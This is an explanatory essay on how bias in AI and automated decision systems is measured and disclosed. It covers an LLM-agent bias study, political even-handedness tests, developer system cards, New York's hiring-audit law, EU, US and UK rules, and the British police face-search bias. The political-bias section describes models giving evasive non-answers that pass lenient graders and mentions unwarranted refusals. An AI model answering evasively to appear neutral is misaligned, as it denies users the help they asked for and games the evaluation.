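A model may also act on someone's behalf, for example by booking an appointment, and its assumptions about that person can affect what it does. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such assumptions in everyday activities, which they took from a US survey of how people spend their time. They had GPT-5.4 turn each activity into a choice between two reasonable actions. The model then played 20 invented people from each racial, gender or political group and chose an action for each person.

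The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 scenarios. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with all of the other characters. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy. In 20 scenarios about formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. If a real assistant assumed that a Native American or Pacific Islander user preferred informal channels, and texted a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, the user would have weaker evidence in a later dispute.

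The 506 scenarios don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for it and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference. With a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt, four attempts would produce a false finding about 19% of the time, or in roughly 150 of the 804 combinations of activity and trait they tested. An initial screen that discarded weak results would lower that number. Most of the findings are probably real, though, because the groups' choices kept the same relative order in more than 92% of the 306 scenarios the researchers repeated on two other models.

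The study then asked 500 US adults which of two disparities more urgently needed review. Across 8,010 choices, people prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases in which every member of a group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political groups, and only modestly. The area of life explained just 6.4% of the variation in priority. People shown the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

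Participants' written explanations give reason not to let a crowd decide what counts as bias. Participants often considered whether a result seemed realistic, and some dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they held. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was what a woman would do. Participants gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity, even when every non-binary character had made the same choice. Alexander and colleagues recommend using such rankings to guide further investigation and keeping a record of dissenting views.

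### Political neutrality as a rival meaning of "unbiased"

Many people who call a language model biased mean that it favours one side in politics. One could test for this by having the model write one essay for a higher minimum wage and another against it, then comparing their quality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.

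eWeek's *Anthropic* reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A model can write two equally one-sided essays and still count as even-handed, and the models rank differently on how often they acknowledge opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Llama 4 in 31% and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%.

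Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. So evasive answers can raise this score as well if the grader is lenient.

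OpenAI's test closes that loophole by counting unwarranted refusals as one of five kinds of political bias. The others are dismissing the user's view, escalating charged language, expressing a political opinion as the model's own and covering one side more fully. Particle.news's *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* reports that the test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. That reduction cannot be converted into Anthropic's percentages. OpenAI calls political bias an open research problem, and Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition of it.

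An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order sets no metric or numerical threshold. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, and a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its pictures as an example of bias.

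This meaning of "unbiased" can conflict with the group measures. A picture generator that showed equal numbers of men and women in every scene would score well on a test of representation but violate the order's requirement of historical accuracy. The order's two principles can also conflict with each other. If one user asks for an essay defending a true claim and another for one defending a false claim, essays of equal quality would be even-handed but less truthful. Name-swap tests are mostly unaffected by this dispute, since people on both sides would object to a model that refused a loan because of the applicant's name.

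### What the developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate sections on political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity. Its contents include no name-swap test of hiring or lending. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts and broadly comparable to it on bias and integrity. Mowshowitz's walkthrough, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the November card for those models keeps a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, which is where the September cards report bias.

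Google agreed in 2023 that its reports on major models would discuss "societal risks such as fairness and bias", according to Fortune (2025). The summary of safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card covers safety, tone and unjustified refusals, but doesn't compare demographic groups. The card also gives its scores only as changes from the previous model. Its text safety score, where lower is better, rose by 1.17 percentage points. That would more than double a violation rate of 1% but barely change a rate of 30%. Readers can't reliably work out the actual rate by adding up changes from older cards, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says its results are not comparable with earlier ones.

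OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported accuracy on both the ambiguous and the unambiguous questions in BBQ. OpenAI's more recent reports begin with other risks. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, starts with cybersecurity, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) starts with disallowed content, mental health, jailbreaks and health.

A buyer therefore can't rank the three companies by bias. Even two BBQ results are comparable only if both developers used the same questions, instructions and settings, and reported both halves of the test. These cards are more useful for comparing a model with its predecessor from the same company, if the developer has kept the test the same.

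### From a benchmark to a deployer's own applicants

A model can pass a name-swap test perfectly and still have a large gap in selection rates. The lender's original model doesn't use names, so changing the name on a file wouldn't affect its decision, yet it approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. If a language model replaced it and produced the same 12-point gap, with names accounting for 2 points, the other 10 would come from the rest of the file, such as income, schools or gaps in employment.

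A deployer should therefore calculate selection rates among its own applicants for each job, and run name-swap tests on its own files with the exact instructions it uses. Instructions can change results considerably. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Customers who access the model another way may not have those instructions. Tests also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists ten Gemini cards that Google published or updated between July and early November 2026.

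*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a way to find the individual decisions that need attention. The method replaces an applicant's protected traits, and details that closely track them, with those of the favoured group, then scores the file again. In tests on public income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed because of those traits, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions by group.

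Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose result changes under the same replacement. The method also misses any revealing detail that nobody has listed. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it. Barach tested the method on conventional scoring models. A deployer that applied it to a language model would have to score each file several times to allow for random variation.

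The deployer also has to track applicants through the whole process. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which several agents scored credit together and produced bias that no single agent accounted for. Requests for evidence can have a similar effect. If an agent asks 20% of B's applicants and 10% of A's for another document, and 30% of those it asks never reply, then out of 1,000 applicants in each group, 60 in B and 30 in A would drop out without being refused. A log of approvals and refusals would not include them, so the deployer needs to record who was asked for more, who replied and how each application ended.

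## What laws require to be measured and disclosed

A lender or employer that has calculated its bias figures may have to disclose them. Laws differ on which metric to use, whether there is a passing threshold, who sees the results and who checks them.

| Law | Metric | Pass mark | Who sees the result | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex, race and both combined | None | Anyone, on the employer's website | An auditor the employer hires, then the city |
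| Colorado's 2024 law, repealed before it took effect | None named | "Reasonable care" | The attorney general, on request | The attorney general |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None named | None | Deployers and regulators | Usually the developer, then regulators |
| Britain's public sector equality duty | None named | "Due regard" | Often nobody outside | The courts |
| A US disparate-impact lawsuit | Whatever the experts on each side defend | No fixed number | The parties, and the public in part | A judge or jury |

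None of these laws contains a number that a model must reach. New York's is the only one that prescribes a formula.

### New York City's formula

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with certain software unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses scoring rates, which do not depend on the employer's own cut-off.

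The auditor calculates ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and their 14 combinations, so a full audit has 23 ratios. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. These are some of the intersectional rows from a sample audit in the rule.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
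| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last row has the only ratio below 0.8 in the sample audit, and it is based on 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. The auditor must still publish the number of applicants in the category, their selection rate and a reason for the exclusion, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

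The summary must also give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown and the date when the employer began using the tool. The employer has to keep the summary online for at least six months after last using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

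An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. But the figure could be used as evidence against the employer under ordinary discrimination law, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rule, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a model's score 40% of the weight, and a CV review and an interview 30% each, has to commission an audit. If it gives all three equal weight and never lets the score overrule the others, the law appears not to apply, even though the model is the same and could produce much the same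 gap.

Employers make this judgement themselves and don't have to tell anyone the result. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
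| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, while others may have decided theirs fell outside the definition or posted an audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops.

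Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective posting could explain the difference. If 50 employers had good results and 50 had bad ones, and 20 of the first group but only one of the second posted them, 95% of the posted audits would show good results.

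### What the published audits contain

A larger collection of audits had less favourable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

This conflicts less with the earlier count than it appears to, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with any low ratio, and each audit can contain 23 or more ratios. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Saying that "half of audits fail" would therefore exaggerate the problem, because small intersectional groups give an audit many chances to produce a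 low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

Missing data is a more serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several they outnumbered applicants whose race and sex were both known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift each ratio by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. In the city's sample audit, for example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but the table excludes another 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could range from 0.51, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all.

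By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28%, which still makes many of the reported passes doubtful.

Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The rule allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit drew applicants' scores from a random number generator, which would give every group nearly the same rate regardless of how the tool treated real people. Employers can also use data pooled from several of a vendor's customers if they contribute their own records or have never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so readers often can't tell whether the figures describe the employer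 that posted them. Pooling can hide gaps between groups within individual jobs, as the pymetrics study found.

Auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparator for impact ratios. As a result, 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. A regulator that wants comparable figures would have to specify the comparator more precisely and collect the underlying counts. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public repository, because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

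### Enforcement in New York

The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for a year at $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with bad figures might therefore hide them and risk the fine rather than risk a lawsuit by publishing them, particularly if it thinks the city is unlikely to investigate.

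In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and how companies posted results. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

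The department relied mainly on complaints, and its system for receiving them barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even a working helpline would have missed most violations, because applicants rarely know that software screened them out. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which conducts these audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.)

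The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, even though the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement.

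The department has since gained more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The law firm's summary of Levine's first ten months describes a focus on pricing, subscriptions, worker protections and algorithmic decisions, but mentions no fine under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law by mid-2025. The threat of enforcement has clearly grown, but employers have little evidence yet of what a violation will cost them.

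### Colorado's change of approach

In 2024 Colorado passed a law to regulate discrimination by AI without specifying a metric. It covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Most deployers would also have had to assess each system every year, describe the metrics they used and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. If they discovered that a system had discriminated, they would have had 90 days to report it.

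Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May before it took effect. Its replacement, which starts in January 2027, relies on telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to appeal.

Critics of the 2024 law considered it vague and expensive, especially for small firms that buy their software. A deployer could not know in advance which gap would count as discrimination or how much testing would count as reasonable care. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but objected that it regulated results regardless of intent. In a December 2025 order, the White House argued that the law might force models to produce false results to avoid affecting groups differently. That could happen if a developer equalized selection rates across groups with different base rates, but the law did not require equal selection rates.

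The case for the old approach is that individual appeals can't reveal a pattern. If every creditworthy applicant the lender refused appealed and won, approvals would rise by 120 to 680 in group A and by 80 to 520 in group B. That would correct every mistaken refusal, but the impact ratio would fall from 0.79 to 0.76. In practice, people with more time and money are more likely to appeal, which could widen the gap further. But an appeal gives a refused applicant a chance of getting the loan, which a report to the attorney general would not. Of the two, Colorado law now provides only for appeals.

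### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, which is usually the developer. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom deployers will use the system. This requirement would help with a model that works badly for group B because the training data contained few people from that group. It would help less with the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, since its records could have been complete and representative and still measured the wrong thing.

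Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to deployers to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups on which the deployer will use it. The Act doesn't specify a metric, so the lender's vendor could truthfully state that its model makes the right decision for 80% of people in each group without mentioning that approval rates are 56% and 44%. A deployer that wants selection rates, error rates and counts should ask for them in its contract.

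Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Private employers are mostly exempt. The deployer has to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It then notifies the regulator of the results. A deployer could complete this assessment without calculating any bias metrics.

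For most of these uses, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the system. Regulators can inspect the technical documentation, which must cover potentially discriminatory impacts, and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish results by group, but an EU database will list most high-risk systems, and public bodies will generally have to include a summary of their rights assessment.

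These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the 2026 delay moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed here and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without the new documentation.

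Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into tests that engineers can run, and a provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the European Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for the delay. A draft standard on managing bias could settle how providers should measure and document disparities, but providers will still have to choose among incompatible fairness criteria.

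### The federal retreat and the states

US federal agencies have largely stopped demanding hiring and lending records on suspicion of disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such cases the lowest possible priority, and the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive its funding. The changes at the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission followed in 2026, as did the Justice Department's opinion on employment.

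Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over hiring, but a rejected applicant lacks the power federal investigators had to inspect a company's records before suing. The federal retreat from these claims therefore reduces the evidence available as well as the number of cases.

PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes an increasingly complex set of rules for employers in the state. Employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 require California employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The regulations don't require a bias test, but a court can consider whether an employer ran one, how good and recent it was, and what the employer did about the results. A careful test can therefore help an employer's defence, which gives employers an incentive to test that New York's law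 doesn't provide. A bad result that the employer ignored can hurt its defence.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it. It doesn't require an audit. Under a Texas law that took effect on the same day, by contrast, a disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that someone intended to discriminate with an AI system. A company that hires in both states could therefore face a claim under the Illinois law but not the Texas one for the same disparity.

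State attorneys general can also act against lenders. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over allegations that included failing to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. No Massachusetts law set a formula or a date for that test, but the state treated the failure to test as part of the violation.

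### Britain's equality duty and algorithm register

The Equality Act requires British public bodies to give "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This duty concerns how they make decisions and doesn't require any particular result. A benefits agency could find a gap between groups in its model's results, consider it seriously and lawfully keep the model, provided the gap isn't itself unlawful discrimination.

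The Court of Appeal showed in 2020 that a public body's equality duty can require evidence about a model. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The court ruled against the police because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the police, since a public body can't pass its equality duty to a supplier. A public body that buys a model therefore needs either the vendor's group-level results or enough access to test the model itself.

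The duty doesn't require the body to publish those results. Britain's central government discloses its use of algorithmic tools through a separate register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for departments in 2024. Departments describe what a tool does, what data it uses, how staff are involved and what risks they have identified. The requirement comes from government policy rather than statute, and it covers only tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The standard doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, so a department can complete its entry without the kind of group figures that the welfare department has released for its fraud model.

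Private companies in Britain have no general duty to measure bias or register their models. They can still face indirect discrimination claims, and a court may then ask for figures on bias.

### How lawsuits bring figures out

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. This can produce far more than a published audit, including individual scores, applicants' details, model versions and the vendor's own tests. But plaintiffs first have to persuade a judge that their claim is plausible, usually without any of that material.

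Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with companies that used its software. He had no selection rates for any group. His evidence included the speed of some rejections, one of them sent at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. The ruling matters for measurement because a vendor holds records from many employers, which a plaintiff who could sue only the employers would have to collect one company at a time.

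In May 2025, the judge let people aged 40 and over join the age claim together. She did not require statistical proof that the software disadvantaged them, leaving that question for later in the case. Workday disclosed its figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications while arguing that the group would be too large to manage. Two months later, the judge ordered the company to list the customers that had turned on certain AI features, so that potential members of the group could be identified.

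Discovery is a poor substitute for regular reporting. It can take years, and courts often let companies keep commercially sensitive records confidential. If the parties settle, the public may never see the rates by age or race. The figures that do emerge come from experts hired by each side, who may disagree about which group to use as the comparator, which jobs to combine and which applicants to leave out.

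Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether an AI hiring score triggers duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on consumer reports (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). If it does, applicants could gain rights to see what the vendor holds on them and dispute mistakes, much as they can with a credit file. A rejected applicant would then learn their own score without having to prove discrimination, but would still need other people's scores to tell whether the tool treated their group worse.

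## How organisations decide which figures to release

Few laws specify which bias figures an organisation must publish, so most organisations can choose. A lender that tracks many such figures has to decide who sees which ones, and its lawyers, analysts and press office may well disagree.

### What each audience can use

| Audience | Most useful figures | Usual argument against release |
|---|---|---|
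| Refused applicants | Their own score and the main reasons for it | Fraudsters could learn to beat the model |
| Companies that buy the model | Counts for each group, job and cut-off | Trade secrets |
| Regulators | Individual records, model versions and internal tests | Liability and legal privilege |
| Journalists and researchers | Counts by group and period, and a way to test the model | Privacy in small groups, trade secrets |
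| The public | Each group's rates, the number of people affected and the results of the previous method | Misreading |

Organisations tend to apply arguments for secrecy too broadly. A lender with a good reason to hide its fraud rules may conclude that it can't publish its approval rates either, even though the rates wouldn't help a fraudster.

### Liability and legal privilege

Lenders' fear that a published gap in approval rates will become evidence in court is realistic, but withholding the figure for that reason serves the lender, and the people it refused have no cause to accept it. Secrecy also protects the lender less than its managers might hope, because a plaintiff who reaches discovery can calculate the gap from the approval records, even if the lender never has.

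Companies often have a lawyer commission bias tests so that legal privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, covers the results. Privilege can protect the lawyer's analysis but not the underlying facts, such as which applicants a lender approved. US credit rules have long included a separate privilege for lenders that test themselves. It covers tests that create new information, such as sending actors to pose as borrowers, but not counts of approvals from existing loan files. To qualify, the lender must also correct any likely violation it finds.

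There is a decent case for some legal privilege, because a lender might never look for problems if every rough draft could become evidence. The case is much weaker once the lender wants to quote the favourable results, and a court may then decide that the lender has given up privilege over the rest. A lender could have lawyers oversee its exploratory work and have analysts produce a separate routine report for release, whose contents it decided in advance.

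### Fraudsters, small groups and trade secrets

Britain's welfare department has withheld details about a fraud model on the grounds that releasing them would help people game it. This argument holds for details that people can act on. If a benefits agency revealed that its model never flags claims below £200, some people would keep their claims just under that amount. Knowing that the model flags 2% of one group and 1% of another wouldn't help them, since they can't easily change their age or ethnicity. Organisations should therefore consider the argument separately for each figure.

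Privacy is a good reason to withhold figures about very small groups, but not about groups of 1,000. If a lender's branch reports that it refused all three of its disabled applicants, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result. Hiding that row may not be enough, because a reader can recover it by subtraction if the lender publishes the figures for all its branches together and for every other branch. The lender could instead publish combined figures for several branches or for a longer period.

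Trade secrets can justify hiding a model's code, weights and training data, but they are a weak reason to hide its results, since a competitor can't rebuild a credit model from two approval rates. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to submit test cases and see the outputs. Such tests don't reveal the code or training data, and auditors can run them before launch and reuse them after the developer retrains the model. But an auditor would also need the lender's records, or at least its counts, to find the lender's 12-point gap.

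Readers can also misread published figures. A newspaper might report that the lender unfairly refused 560 people in group B, when only 80 of them would have repaid. The lender should publish the table with an explanation, because readers who get no figures will guess. Delay makes sense if the lender knows the figures are misleading, for example because they include only early defaults, but it should then say when it will publish.

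Confidential disclosure lets a regulator examine data on small groups, fraud rules and source code without revealing them to neighbours, fraudsters or competitors. The organisation may still fear liability, since the regulator itself may sue. Disclosure also achieves little if the regulator has no staff or no wish to act, and it can't settle whether the public wants the model used at all. The organisation can still publish the main rates and announce that the regulator has the rest.

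### The police face-search system

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The software scores each photograph for similarity and returns those above a cut-off. A trained operator then compares the faces, and an investigating officer looks for other evidence. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test.

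The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the test. Among other things, it measured how often the software wrongly returned a match when the person in the picture wasn't in the database. At one setting, this false-match rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, the news site DIGIT reported. The rate was highest for Black women, at 9.9%, according to the criminal justice site Russell Webster. If half the Black subjects were women, the rate for Black men would have been about 1%, so figures by race alone would have hidden how much higher the rate was for Black women.

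A false match endangers the person whose custody photograph came up, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. The two are often of the same race and sex, and the person in the custody photograph may have no criminal convictions.

Some of the dates below come from *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister. Others come from police documents that Wilding and Boffey describe in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

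| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The Home Office received the first findings of bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learned of the bias. They raised the cut-off, then reversed the change a month later |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers learned of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivered its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learned of the bias |
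| December 4, 2025 | The Home Office published the results |

The higher cut-off greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and police forces complained that they were losing investigative leads. At 25,000 searches a month, the number producing a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

The police chiefs probably faced a real trade-off. Even for Black women, false matches occurred in only about 10% of test searches, so they can't explain a 42-point fall unless they were much more common in real searches. Many of the lost leads were therefore probably correct. But Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and unlikely to survive a legal challenge. Counts of how many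 matches led officers to the right person at each cut-off would have shown what the police were giving up.

The secrecy is harder to defend than the reversal. If forces searched at the current rate throughout, they ran about 350,000 searches between the reversal and the publication of the results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The good reasons for withholding figures from the public do not apply here, because the ICO could have received the results in confidence and they contained nothing that would help a criminal avoid a search.

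The Home Office and the police chiefs also refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off was in use. Yet forces that scan crowds with live cameras publish their cut-offs on their websites, according to a government source in PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition*. Most use 0.64, while Suffolk and Essex use 0.55 with a different algorithm. Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable, so 0.55 isn't necessarily laxer. If publishing the cut-off is safe for live cameras, it is hard to see why it would be dangerous for searches of old photographs.

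The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously, and that it had already bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. It stressed that trained officers review every result before anyone takes action. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office deserves some credit for publishing the laboratory's full report, but its own summary described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", from which few readers would infer a hundredfold difference.

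Human review is a real safeguard, but it is difficult because the software picks out the faces that look most alike. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Several police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, called the lack of known harm "more by luck than design". Gould (2026), a solicitor whose client was arrested after a face match, quotes their statement in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. One arrest can't show whether the demographic bias was to blame. The inspectorate's remit includes finding out whether the bias has affected people.

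The replacement algorithm, from the company Idemia, has taken longer than the Home Office first suggested. In December 2025 the department expected operational tests early in 2026. In late March, Jones (2026), in *Police*, told Parliament that they would take place "in the coming months". Asked when police forces would get the algorithm, Jones gave no date but said the government had committed £26 million to the new system.

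The Home Office has also described the replacement in two different ways. Its spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the replacement's test claims only that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. Police can change those settings later as a matter of operational policy. Forces that complained about lost leads in 2024 could complain again, and a chief constable acting for all forces could lower the cut-off.

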